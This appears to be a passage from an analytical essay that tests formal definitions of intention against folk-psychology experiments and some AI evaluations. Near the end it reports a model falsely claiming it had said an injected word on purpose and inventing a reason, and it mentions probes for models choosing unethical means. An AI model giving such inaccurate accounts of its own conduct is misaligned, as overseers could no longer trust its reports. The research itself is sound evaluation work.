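Cohen and Levesque's definition also has some trouble with the two walkers. Owen has the goal of reaching the hut, believes that he isn't there yet, and never gives up the goal before he arrives. He therefore has a persistent goal, although it persists only because he keeps reaching the same conclusion. The definition separates him from Nora if the detour comes up, since he then drops the goal while still believing he could achieve it. To separate them on the uneventful walk, it would need to require that the agent would keep the goal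 under a range of circumstances, not only the actual ones.

### Two linked video games

Bratman's best-known test case, from *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), concerns whether several intentions held at one time are consistent with each other, rather than whether one intention persists over time.

An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once. In each game she tries to guide a missile into a target, and she wins a prize for hitting either one. The games are linked so that she can't hit both. If she is about to hit both targets at once, both machines shut down and she wins nothing. She knows this, but each target is hard to hit, so she decides that her best chance of winning is to try for both.

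To apply the formulas to this case, suppose she has a 0.1 chance of hitting the first target, a 0.1 chance of hitting the second, and a 0.8 chance of hitting neither. The prize is worth 10 and the effort of playing has a disutility of 0.5. Playing is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5, and not playing is worth 0. As before, we suppose that she doesn't play, but fix the results at what they would have been if she had.

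| What we fix | Not playing is then worth | At least 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The first game's result | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | No |
| The second game's result | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | No |
| Both results | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Yes |

By the 2018 definition, the player intends to affect the results of both games, because neither result passes the test alone but the two together do. She also intends to hit the first target and intends to hit the second, because a hit is possible in each game and is the best result that game can have. Yet she is certain that she can't hit both.

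Each hit counts as intended whenever the effort is small enough to make playing worthwhile. For example, if the effort had a disutility of 1.2, playing would be worth 0.8, and fixing either result would be enough by itself, so each hit would again count as intended.

The definition doesn't imply that she intends to hit both targets together, because it counts only results that the agent considers possible. But if we treat the pair of results as a single outcome, it has a stranger implication, that she intends both to hit the first target and to miss it. The best possible pairs are "hit the first and miss the second" and "miss the first and hit the second", which are equally good. The definition counts any value that ties for best as intended, so it implies that she intends each of these pairs.

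The Ward definition avoids that contradiction by attributing intentions one setting at a time. We need to fix the first game's result only in the setting where she hits the first target, and the second game's result only where she hits the second. Both fixes are needed because each hit is worth 1. The player therefore intentionally causes the first hit in one setting and the second hit in another, but never both in the same setting. While she is playing, however, she doesn't know which setting she is in. What she is trying to do at that moment therefore has to include what she would intentionally cause in every setting she thinks possible, and that includes both hits.

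Bratman thinks intentions can't work like this. In an example from Ashton's summary of his view, someone in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow can't sensibly also intend to fly to Shenzhen tomorrow. If the player intended to hit each target, she would be making the same mistake. But she isn't being irrational, since playing both games is the best way to win the prize, so Bratman concludes that she doesn't intend to hit either target. He also thinks that if she hits the first one, she hits it intentionally, because she wanted to hit it, was trying to hit it and succeeded through her skill. So someone can do something intentionally without intending to do that very thing, as long as they are aiming at it.

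Some philosophers resist this conclusion. Hugh McCann argued that if it is irrational to intend two things known to be incompatible, it should be just as irrational to try to achieve both. The player would then be as irrational for having two aims as for having two intentions. But people often pursue incompatible aims without any obvious mistake. A researcher may apply for two fellowships in different cities whose rules prevent anyone from winning both, because applying for both improves her chances of getting one. She would be foolish, though, to rent a flat in both cities for the following year. The requirement of consistency seems to apply to what she relies on when making further plans, not to what she is trying to achieve.

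If this is right, the video games are only a weak objection to the causal-model definitions as accounts of *aiming*. The player steers one missile towards each target, and we couldn't explain what her two hands are doing without mentioning both targets, so an account of aiming ought to include both.

The definitions fail here as accounts of planning, and adding a rule that discards intended outcomes the agent believes to be jointly impossible doesn't help. Nothing favours one target over the other, so the rule would have to discard both hits. The player would still intend to win the prize, because not playing would be worth 2 if the prize were held fixed. That plan is consistent and probably the right one to attribute to her, but the formula would no longer include the targets she is steering at. No list of intended outcomes can include both hits and satisfy Bratman's rule.

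Ordinary usage also seems to distinguish goals from intentions. In Malle and Knobe's view, someone who "bought a ticket with the intention of winning the jackpot" has a goal rather than a true intention, because she can't control whether she wins. By that standard, the intention *with which* an agent acts, as the Ward definition captures it, is closer to a goal that guides action than to an intention.

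For judging intentional action, this difference matters more beforehand than once the person is acting. Before July, Nora's friends need to know whether she has decided to come or merely likes the idea, and they can't tell from her preferences alone. Once she is walking up to the hut, they no longer need a deposit or an announcement as evidence that she meant to go, and it matters little to them whether she decided in March or that morning.

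## Where do skill and control enter?

In their third study, Malle and Knobe tested whether people require skill before they say that someone did something intentionally. They used a story in which David and his friends can't agree on whether to go to a movie, so he tosses a coin, and tails means they go. David wants to see the movie, and the coin lands on tails.

Malle and Nelson describe a study of 132 undergraduates that varied three features of the story: whether David wanted to see the movie, whether he heard the suggestion that tails would mean going, and whether he could make a coin land on the side he wanted. In the skilled version, "by now, he almost always succeeds"; in the other, he had never done better than chance. The students then said whether David had tried to make the coin land on tails, and whether he had made it land on tails intentionally.

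| Question | What David had | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did he try? | Desire and belief | 81% |
| | Desire only | 21% |
| | Belief only | 31% |
| Did he do it intentionally? | Desire, belief and skill | 76% |
| | Desire and belief only | 3% |

The 3% is surprisingly low, because David had an even chance of getting tails. The novice at darts had a far smaller chance of hitting the triple 20, yet 16% of students said he hit it intentionally. These were different stories and different students, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people don't deny that a result was intentional just because the odds were poor. Without the skill, David couldn't make tails any more likely by trying for it. He lacked *control*, meaning the result depended on chance and not on his guidance.

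Later evidence of skill can also change how people judge an earlier act. In another version of the dart story, the novice hits the triple 20 twice in a row, and 55% of students then said that he had hit it intentionally the first time. The first throw is unchanged, and the second hit only makes it more likely that he could aim all along.

### Lucky shots that kill

People seem to care less about skill when the act is immoral. In *Intentional action in folk psychology*, Knobe (2003) concluded from four experiments that moral evaluation affects what people call intentional and is probably part of the concept of intentional action.

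Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* recounts two cases of a lucky shot. In the first, a man who is bad with a rifle wants to win a shooting contest. His hands slip and the shot goes wild, but the bullet hits the target anyway. Most people won't say that he hit the target intentionally. In the second, an equally lucky shooter fires at his aunt and kills her, and people say that he killed her intentionally.

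In *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, Malle took this to raise the question of whether people have a single concept of intentional action. If skill is a necessary component, it ought to be necessary for murder too. One could keep the requirement by saying that people think of the killing as something the man did by pulling a trigger, which almost anyone has the skill to do. But the man in the contest also hit his target by pulling a trigger, so this defence works only if people apply a stricter standard of skill to the contest. Perhaps they do because a contest tests accurate aim, which hardly matters to the wrongness of shooting at one's aunt.

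Badness can't be the full explanation either. In a 2005 experiment by the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer, someone stops a nuclear reactor from exploding by guessing a ten-digit password. People said that he prevented the explosion intentionally, although he had almost no control over whether his guess was right. Knobe's better-known story about a company chairman raises a related puzzle about side effects, whereas the shooter and the password guesser were both trying to achieve the result.

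### The same intention at any odds

The causal-model definitions have no term for skill. Suppose a novice and an expert at darts each value a hit at 10 and the act of throwing at −0.1. The novice has a 0.02 chance of hitting and the expert has a 0.9 chance, and both know their own odds.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 9 − 0.1 = 8.9 |
| Not throwing, nothing fixed | 0 | 0 |
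| Not throwing, result fixed | 0.2 | 9 |

For both players, throwing is better than not throwing, but if the result were held fixed, not throwing would be better. A hit is also the best result either can get. Under the 2018 definition, both therefore intend to hit the target, and neither intends it more than the other. As with the assassin who fired from far away, the odds affect only whether the player throws. If the novice's chance of hitting fell below 0.01, he would do better not to throw.

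The Ward definition counts the novice's lucky hit as intended, just as it does an ordinary hit by the expert. It does exclude one kind of luck, where the result would have been the same whatever the agent did, as when the submarines never received the spy's signal. But the novice's hit depended on his throw as well as on luck, so it is not excluded.

Requiring that the agent give success a probability of at least one half would not capture skill, because the probabilities in the definitions are the agent's own and skill depends on what the agent can really do. The requirement would exclude the novice, but it would let in unskilled David, who expects tails half the time. It would also exclude an excellent bowler in a story by Alfred Mele and Fiery Cushman, who thinks the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. The pins are ordinary wooden ones, he knocks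 them down easily, and most people said that he did so intentionally.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a better candidate in their definition of blameworthiness. To work out how far someone is to blame for a result, they first calculate how much more likely his action made it than some alternative would have:

δ = Pr(result if he does a) − Pr(result if he does a′)

or 0 if this is negative. They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost him more. Compared with not throwing, δ for a hit is 0.02 for the novice and 0.9 for the expert. Their definition of praise also begins with δ, and it gives no praise at all for a result that the agent didn't intend. So before any adjustment for costs, the novice deserves very little praise for his hit and the expert deserves a lot. This agrees with Malle, who holds that credit and blame depend on how skilfully someone acted as well as on what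 was in his mind beforehand.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also let us calculate δ from any probabilities we think appropriate, including the real ones. We could therefore combine their definitions and say that someone brings about a result intentionally if he intends it and δ is large when calculated from the real probabilities. The bowler would then count as acting intentionally, despite his low expectations.

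David's case shows that the choice of alternative still matters. If we compare his toss with not tossing the coin, δ is 0.5 even without the skill. If we compare it with a toss in which he doesn't care how the coin lands, δ is 0 without the skill and 0.45 with it, assuming he gets tails 95% of the time when he tries. The second comparison fits the students' answers much better, and it is also the more natural one, since his friends were expecting somebody to toss a coin.

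The aunt's death is a worse problem for this proposal. Her nephew's wild shot had little chance of killing her, so δ is small, and the combined definition would imply that he did not kill her intentionally. The original definitions, which have no term for skill, at least match people's judgment that he meant to kill her, and under them this is enough to make the killing intentional. Adding control therefore makes the definition fit ordinary judgments better for games but worse for killings.

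### "Hopes" and "intends"

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think their definition captures much of the ordinary use of "intends" when the action is certain or nearly certain to have its effect. Otherwise, they say, people often use "hopes", as with the lottery ticket. They find it just as strange to say that a doctor intends to cure her patient when the operation has only a 30% chance of complete success, though she certainly hopes to.

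This remark is about odds and only indirectly about skill, since the doctor may be the best surgeon in the country and still have a patient whose disease is usually fatal. "Hopes" is also too weak for what the definition describes. The patient's family hope for a cure just as much as the doctor does, but she is operating in order to cure him. The guarantee test identifies this purpose because she would stop operating if he were going to recover just as well without her.

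"Tries" is a better word for this, since it sounds natural to say that a doctor tried to cure a patient whose chances were poor. Malle and Knobe also used it to measure intention in Study 3. But their question measures intention only if people who try to do something also intend it, and Bratman denies this in the case of the two linked video games. If he is right, the 81% figure shows that students thought David was aiming at tails, but not whether they would have said that he intended tails.

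One can defend the lack of a term for skill by saying that skill is part of acting intentionally but not of intending. Malle and Nelson report that, for this reason, skill was predicted to affect the answers to the second question about David in Study 3 but not the first. If the formulas define only what an agent intends, they should treat the novice and the expert alike.

This is a good defence of the definitions of intended outcomes, but it is less help with the first part of the 2018 definition, which covers intended actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce that part as a way to tell whether someone did something or it was an accident, which depends on what happened as well as on what the agent wanted.

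### The right result by the wrong route

A person's desire to do something can cause them to do it by accident. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber is holding a companion who has lost his footing, and he knows that he could save himself by letting go of the rope. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. His desire to save himself and his belief about how to do it caused him to let go, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, in which a desire or an intention causes the wanted result in the wrong way.

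Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that by the time the climber let go, he couldn't have done anything else. Under their definition, he therefore didn't intend to let go, any more than someone with epilepsy intends to have a seizure. If he had stayed calm, he would have had a choice and could have let go intentionally at the same moment.

They have a different answer to a case from Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Thinking about the plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Suppose that his uncle's death is worth 100 to Louis, that killing a stranger is worth −100, and that Louis sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that this pedestrian is his uncle. Running the man over is then worth

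0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × (−100) = −99.8

and missing him is worth 0. Louis would much rather have missed him, so by the definition he did not intend to run him over, and did not intend his uncle's death by doing so.

This gives the right result, but only because Louis doesn't recognise his uncle. Suppose instead that he sees his uncle step into the road, and the sight makes his hands shake so badly that he loses control of the car. With −1 for damage to the car, running his uncle over is now worth 99 to Louis, and steering away is still worth 0. If the model includes steering away as a possible action, Louis counts as intending to run his uncle over. He also counts as intending to kill him, because steering away would be worth 100 if his uncle were going to die either way. Yet running him over was still an accident.

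We can avoid this verdict by saying, as with the climber, that Louis had no alternative once his hands began to shake. That is sensible, but nothing in his utilities, his probabilities or the equations implies it. The modeller has to leave out the other action because Louis had lost control, so the definition gives the right answer only after the modeller has judged that he lost control, which is what made this an accident. The condition is also all or nothing, whereas people can lose only some of their control over a car.

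Leaving out alternatives doesn't help at all if the agent acts freely and things go astray afterwards. In another well-known example, a gunman fires at his victim and misses, but the noise starts a stampede, and the animals trample the victim to death. The gunman could have gone home instead. He wanted the victim dead, he fired in order to kill him, and the shot caused his death. Philosophers usually deny that he killed the victim intentionally. (Ordinary people may be less sure, given what they say about the aunt. A fairer test would be a man at a fairground who shoots at a bell to win a prize and misses, but startles a horse that kicks the bell.)

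The 2018 definition correctly implies that the gunman intended the death. It places no condition on how the death came about, because its test for intended outcomes doesn't depend on what happens after the action.

The Ward definition might seem to do better, since it implies that the agent's decision is an actual cause of the result. But this means a cause in the agent's own model. Suppose that the gunman's model contains only his shot A, a background variable B for whether conditions are right, and the equation

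Death = A × B

He gives B = 1 a probability of 0.5 and values the death at 100 and firing at −1. Firing is worth 49, and going home would be worth 50 if the death were held fixed where B = 1, so he intentionally causes the death in that setting. On the day, he fires and the victim dies, as his model predicts for B = 1. His decision is a cause of the death in this model, since the victim lives if he goes home. The model includes neither the bullet nor the animals, so it can't distinguish a death caused by one from a death caused by the other.

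A more detailed model doesn't solve this. Let the shot first cause the bullet to strike, and let the strike cause the death:

Strike = A × B

Death = Strike

The gunman fired, the bullet missed and the victim died, but these equations don't allow that combination in any setting. The definition attributes intentions in one setting at a time, so it can't be applied to what actually happened.

The actual route appears in the gunman's model only if he thought of it beforehand. Suppose that he gives a fatal stampede a probability of 0.05, in addition to the 0.5 for a hit. Firing is then worth 55 − 1 = 54. Fixing the death where the bullet hits makes going home worth only 50, so we also have to fix it where the stampede kills, which brings the value to 55. By the Ward definition, he then intentionally causes the death by stampede. This seems right, because he was counting on the animals as a second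 chance. If he gives the stampede a probability of only 0.005, firing is worth 49.5. Fixing the death where the bullet hits is now enough, and the stampede drops out. (Dividing the hits into several settings could bring it back in, as it did with the surgeon's ten-year remission.)

So we can use causation in the agent's own model to identify the routes he was relying on. To find out whether events followed one of them, we need to compare that model with a second one that describes what really happened. One could require, for instance, that every means the agent intended occurred and helped produce the result. The gunman intends the bullet to strike, since going home would be worth 50 if the strike were fixed. The bullet didn't strike, so he would fail this requirement.

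Louis would still pass it. He recognised his uncle, and the car hit and killed him, so every step Louis could have planned took place. The causal chain went wrong earlier, between his wanting to run his uncle over and his hands moving on the wheel. Causal models of agents don't usually represent that part of the chain. They contain a variable for the action, and it takes whatever value the agent chooses.

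### Measuring an agent's influence

Filip Cano Córdoba and his co-authors measure influence as a separate quantity in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). They use a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. They consider a possible aim, such as reaching a certain set of states, and examine how well the agent's behaviour serves it, without needing to know the agent's utilities.

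In any state, some policy gives the highest probability of achieving the aim, and some policy gives the lowest. Call these P_max and P_min, and let P be the probability under the agent's own policy. The *scope of agency* is the gap between the two extremes:

scope = P_max − P_min

The *intention quotient* measures how close the agent comes to doing its best for the aim:

quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

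*Towards Responsible AI*, which is Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, calls the first quantity simply "agency".

To assess a whole sequence of states, the 2023 paper averages the quotients, weighting each by the scope in that state. Suppose a driver could change the chance of a collision by 0.8 at one moment, when his quotient for colliding is 0.25, and by only 0.1 a second later, when his quotient is 1. The weighted average is (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.9, or about 0.33, compared with about 0.63 if both moments counted equally. The later moment makes little difference because he could do little by then to change the chance of a collision. If Louis could no longer affect where the car went, that moment would have no weight.

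The dart players' worst policy for hitting the target is not to throw, and their best is to throw as well as they can. The novice therefore has a scope of 0.02 and the expert a scope of 0.9, while both have a quotient of 1. The account distinguishes how hard they are trying from how much they can achieve, as Malle and Knobe's students did.

It also fits Study 3. If David has to toss the coin, his scope without the skill is 0, because tails has a probability of 0.5 whatever he does. If he can learn to get either side 95% of the time, his scope is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Multiplying the scope by the quotient gives P − P_min, which is also Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ when the alternative is the one least likely to produce the result. So the two accounts use much the same measure of influence, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use it to assess blame and the other account uses it to assess evidence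 of intention.

How close this comes to skill depends on which actions the model includes. For the novice, we included only the throws he is able to make. If we instead include every movement a human arm could make, the best policy might hit the target 95% of the time, which would raise his scope to 0.95 and lower his quotient to 0.02 / 0.95, or about 0.02. He would then look like someone who could easily hit the target and is hardly trying. The 2023 paper allows for this to some extent, since it treats uncertainty about an agent's knowledge and resources as a reason for uncertainty about its intentions.

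The scope of agency also plays a different role from that of skill in the folk concept. Cano Córdoba and his co-authors conclude that when the scope of agency is very low, any assessment of intentional behaviour will be very weak. By contrast, the students who read about David took his lack of skill as a reason to deny that he had intentionally made the coin land on tails, and only 3% said that he had.

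The measure also doesn't depend on how the death comes about. When the gunman fires, his scope includes every way the shot might kill, whether by the bullet or by the stampede. Once he has missed, he can do nothing more to affect whether the victim dies, so the later states have no weight. The assessment therefore depends only on the moment he pulled the trigger, and the result is the same as if the bullet had struck.

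## Must the agent be aware of what it is doing?

Awareness, the last of the five components, is knowing what one is doing while one does it. It can exist without belief about consequences, and vice versa, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone leaning against a wall may know that the switch behind her controls the light without knowing that she is pressing it. A guest who tries an unlabelled switch knows that he is pressing it but not what it will do.

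Knowing that a result will follow doesn't make it an aim either. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, gives the example of smokers who know that they are damaging their lungs. They would quit if cigarettes stopped giving them pleasure, but not if cigarettes stopped damaging their lungs, so the damage isn't their aim. In the ordinary concept, awareness helps to separate what people do intentionally from what they do without noticing.

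Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition has no term for the agent's awareness of what it is doing. It uses only the probabilities the agent has before it acts, so it doesn't consider what the agent knows during the action.

### A welcome accident

Ruth has finished her book and is about to turn off the lamp. She reaches for a glass of water, her elbow knocks the switch, and the room goes dark. She would gladly have pressed the switch, but she didn't know she was pressing it.

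Suppose darkness is worth 5 to Ruth and the effort of pressing the switch is worth −0.1. Pressing it is worth 4.9 and leaving it alone is worth 0. Ruth pressed the switch, she could have left it alone, and pressing it was better, so by the Halpern–Kleiman-Weiner definition she intended to press it. By the same definition, she also intended to make the room dark, because if the room were going to be dark anyway, leaving the switch alone would be worth 5, which is more than pressing it.

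If she had pressed the switch on purpose, the action, the utilities and the probabilities would have been the same, so the definition must classify both cases the same way.

The definition does better with unwelcome accidents. If Ruth's elbow had knocked the water onto her book, she would have been worse off than if it hadn't, so the definition would correctly imply that she didn't intend the spill. Most slips that people discuss are unwelcome, which may be why the problem is easy to miss.

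People care whether an agent is aware of what she is doing. Students blamed Joan Edmonds far less when a switchboard error turned a call to her mother into one to her colleague. If a modeller gives Edmonds two possible actions, calling her colleague and not calling him, she counts as intending the call. If the action is instead "dialling her mother's number", the call to her colleague is an unforeseen result, so she doesn't count as intending it. The second model gives the right answer because it describes her action as she understood it at the time.

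### Did she have an alternative?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner answer such cases by saying that the agent had no alternative, as they do for an epileptic seizure and for the climber who lets go of the rope. On their account, if Ruth couldn't have done anything else when her elbow hit the switch, she didn't intend to press it.

This is much less plausible for Ruth than for someone having a seizure. Her arm was under her control, and had anyone warned her, she would have kept her elbow in. The only thing that stopped her from choosing whether to press the switch was that she didn't know she was about to. As with Louis's loss of control at the wheel, the modeller has to make the crucial judgment, here that she was unaware, before applying the formula.

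Removing the alternative also causes a technical problem. The list of possible actions is part of a model's fixed vocabulary, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume, for simplicity, is the same in every model the agent considers possible. So a single model can't give Ruth a choice in settings where she presses the switch deliberately but none where she slips. The modeller needs a different model for each, and has to know which one applies before using the definition. And if Ruth's only possible action is the movement she made, the definition implies that she didn't intend to reach for the water either. To avoid that, the modeller would need separate action variables for reaching and for pressing the switch.

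A more principled version of the reply relies on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's description of the values of the action variable as "the actions that the agent can choose among". Ruth was choosing whether to have a drink, not whether to press the switch, so pressing it arguably shouldn't be a value of that variable. This seems to be the right way to read the formalism. But it makes awareness a condition for including an action in the model, when we were supposed to use the definition to determine whether the action was an accident.

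The informal idea behind the 2018 definition is that an agent who intends a result would have acted differently if its action had made no difference to that result. This idea handles Ruth's case better than the formula does. Her elbow would have hit the switch even if the lamp had been about to go out on a timer, so by this test she didn't intend the darkness. The formula goes wrong because it assumes she would have done whatever maximised her expected utility, when the movement of her elbow wasn't an attempt to maximise anything. Compagno objects to this assumption on more general grounds. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, he thinks we should discover people's intentions from what they actually do, and only then ask whether they acted rationally.

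### Watching what the agent does

Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that relies on behaviour in this way. It uses a causal model of the world as it is, not as the agent believes it to be. It needs no utilities and instead uses a *policy oracle*, a function that gives the policy the agent would follow under each possible intervention. If M is the model and Γ the oracle, Γ(M) is the policy the agent follows when nobody intervenes.

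The agent *behaviourally intends* to cause the outcome of O in a setting e if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with **Y** fixed in the chosen settings)

for some set of variables **Y** that contains O, where e is among the settings chosen for O. Fixing and minimality work as they do in the subjective definition. The inequality between expected utilities has gone, and in its place is an observable change in what the agent does.

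Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two assumptions:

1. The agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention.
2. It follows its policy instead of the alternative only if the policy is strictly better.

The proof uses the fact that fixing outcomes at the values a policy would produce doesn't change how good that policy is. Suppose the agent switches to an alternative when we fix the outcomes. Because the agent is robustly optimal, the alternative must now be at least as good as the original policy, as the subjective definition requires. Conversely, suppose the alternative becomes at least as good once we fix the outcomes. If it becomes better, an optimal agent has to switch. If it becomes only equally good, an optimal agent could keep the original policy, so the proof needs the second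 assumption to make it switch.

The definitions disagree about Ruth, who violates the first assumption. If the lamp were about to go out anyway, leaving the switch alone would be worth 5 and pressing it 4.9, but her elbow would still hit it. Her behaviour wouldn't change, so she didn't behaviourally intend the darkness. This is the verdict we wanted, and we reached it without first deciding whether she had a choice.

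The behavioural definition doesn't require awareness. A thermostat turns the boiler off when another heater keeps the room warm, so it behaviourally intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, and say that attributing them is more appropriate the better we can model a system as maximising utility. That condition concerns how the system adapts, and a system could meet it without knowing what it was doing.

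### Coins, bananas and later models

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to programs that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One program was trained on the ordinary version, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this program, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end, so by the test it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin and stopped heading for the end, so by the test it had intended to get the coin. The full test also requires checking larger sets of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible in practice, so the result for the first program shows only that getting the coin wasn't by itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

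They also tried the test on GPT-4, then a leading language model. They instructed it to make the user say "banana" once, and it answered a question about breakfast by hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple instead. So under the test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on once the user had said "monkey".

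These were individual conversations from 2024, and a language model may change its answer for trivial reasons. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, therefore turned the test into sets of multiple-choice questions. In one example, a user has a headache, and the options include suggesting a painkiller or rest in a quiet room. The researchers then add that the user has already taken a painkiller. A model that suggested the painkiller passes if it now chooses a different helpful option. GPT-4 and the largest Claude, Llama and Mistral models of the time scored almost perfectly, and the smallest models did worst.

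The researchers used a further set of questions to look for unethical means to a goal, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get her job. Several models scored about 0.25, the score random answers would produce. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence until we know how often answers change by chance.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's written reasoning at 240 points, added one sentence, and made the model choose an action at once. A sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct usually redirected it, and did so in 62.5% of the cases where the model had given at least a 95% probability to the action it eventually took. A neutral sentence that named no action changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

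The 9.6% doesn't carry over directly to the banana game, because the experiment didn't test intention and its sentences went into the model's reasoning rather than a user's message. But the result suggests that tests of intention need a control. Besides testing a sentence that guarantees the outcome, researchers should test one of similar form that guarantees nothing, and count only the difference between their effects.

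### What did the model think it was doing?

Such a control would help explain why GPT-4 provided the translation and then refused it. In the sentence he added, the user said he already had the knowledge, but he also named the dangerous subject. Researchers could test the two separately, adding a sentence that names the subject in one prompt and only "I already know what this text explains" in another. If GPT-4 refused only the first, it probably wasn't aiming to give the user that knowledge.

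We still wouldn't know which of Ward and colleagues' two explanations was right, a missing belief or a changed goal. Suppose translating is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0, with harm subtracted as follows.

| | Translating, before the subject is named | Translating, after |
|---|---|---|
| Missing belief: the model sees no harm at first, then expects harm of 5 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Changed goal: the model expects the same harm throughout, but its weight rises from 0.5 to 5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

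Under either explanation, the model translates first and then refuses. The equivalence theorem can't show which is correct, because both violate its conditions. If a belief was missing, the observer's causal model didn't match the agent's, and if the goal changed, the agent wasn't maximising a single utility function throughout.

One could ask GPT-4 in a separate conversation what the text is about. A correct answer would make it less likely that the model lacked the belief, but it wouldn't show that the model had made the connection while translating. Likewise, Ruth could have said where the switch was if anybody had asked her.

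Asking a model whether it meant to do something has its own difficulties. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a word into a model's reply and then asked the model whether it had said the word intentionally or by accident. By default, the model said it was an accident. When the researchers also added the pattern of internal activity representing the word's concept to the model's processing of the earlier text, the model claimed that it had said the word on purpose, and sometimes made up a reason.

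The conversation's text was the same in both conditions, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal states, as one would expect of a report based on some kind of awareness. However, the researchers had inserted the word each time, so the model's claim to have intended it was false, which shows that a report can depend on a model's internal states and still be wrong about what the model did.

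### Acting from habit

Some programs can't give a report at all. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin consider *model-free* learners, which find out by trial and error which actions bring rewards in which states, but never learn to predict what an action will lead to. After training, such a program looks up the action for its current state. Ashton and Franklin compare this with "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, though they warn that psychologists dispute whether the mind has separate fast and slow systems.

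They argue that a model-free learner can still have intentions, because people act intentionally from habit. Here they rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that someone needn't be thinking of her intention as she acts, as long as the intention initiates and guides the action and she could become conscious of that intention.

Ashton and Franklin next look for the desire and the belief that Duff's definition of intention requires. The rewards supply the desire, but the belief is harder to find. Training made the program more likely to choose actions that had led to rewards, and they suggest that this might be enough, but add, "Perhaps we are stretching belief too far." The subjective definitions cannot be applied to the program because it has no causal model. They conclude that we may be able to call such a program intentional only if we consider it together with the environment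 that trained it.

The first CoinRun program shows a problem with this proposal. The game rewarded it for reaching the coin, and running to the right had always brought it there, so it intended to get the coin on Ashton and Franklin's reading of Duff, but not by the behavioural test. The training environment can't settle whether it did, because the coin was always at the end of the level there. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar question about a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. Even if we agree on what cheese is and have a working concept of intention, we still have to decide what counts as wanting cheese.

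But the behavioural test can also misclassify habitual actions. Suppose Ruth turns on the hall light every evening as she comes home. One evening the hall is already bright, and she presses the switch anyway. Her behaviour doesn't change when the result is guaranteed, so by the test she doesn't intend to light the hall. On an ordinary evening, though, most people would presumably say that she turned on the light intentionally. A model-free learner will often fail the test in the same way if its training never included a state where the result was already guaranteed.

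English-speaking courts recognise a defence of *automatism* for people who had no awareness of what they were doing, such as sleepwalkers. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that if model-free learners are like sleepwalkers, perhaps they can't act intentionally. They think provocation, in which someone briefly loses control, is a better match for System 1. Provocation reduces guilt without removing it. The comparison may show that an act can be intentional without being planned, but someone who lashes out in anger usually knows that he is hitting somebody, so it doesn't show that a program without awareness is more like the provoked person than the sleepwalker.

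Schlosser's account of habit is also more demanding than the argument needs. He requires that the agent either has a conscious intention when she starts to act or consciously formed a relevant one earlier. Ruth once decided to turn on the hall light when she came home, but nothing in a model-free learner's training has to correspond to such a decision. So the argument supports intention without planning or present attention to the action, but not intention in an agent that was never aware of anything.

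Schlosser's condition may also be closer to the ordinary concept than a requirement of constant attention. If someone had asked Ruth what she was doing as she pressed the hall switch, she could have answered at once that she was turning on the light. If asked when her elbow hit the switch by the bed, she would have said she was getting a drink of water.

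## Why do people call some side effects intentional when the definitions do not?

Unlike Ruth, who didn't know that she was pressing the switch by her bed, some agents know exactly what side effect their action will have, don't care about it either way, and act for some other reason. Alfred Mele once held that nobody can bring about such a side effect intentionally, while Bratman held that people sometimes do. Malle and Knobe's 1997 work seemed to support Mele's view, because it suggested that people call a result intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. Knobe later decided that this conclusion had been too hasty.

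### The chairman and the environment

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In the first, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He wants as much profit as he can get, so he tells the vice-president to start the programme, and it harms the environment. In the second version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman says that he doesn't care at all about that.

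In the harm version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In the help version, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

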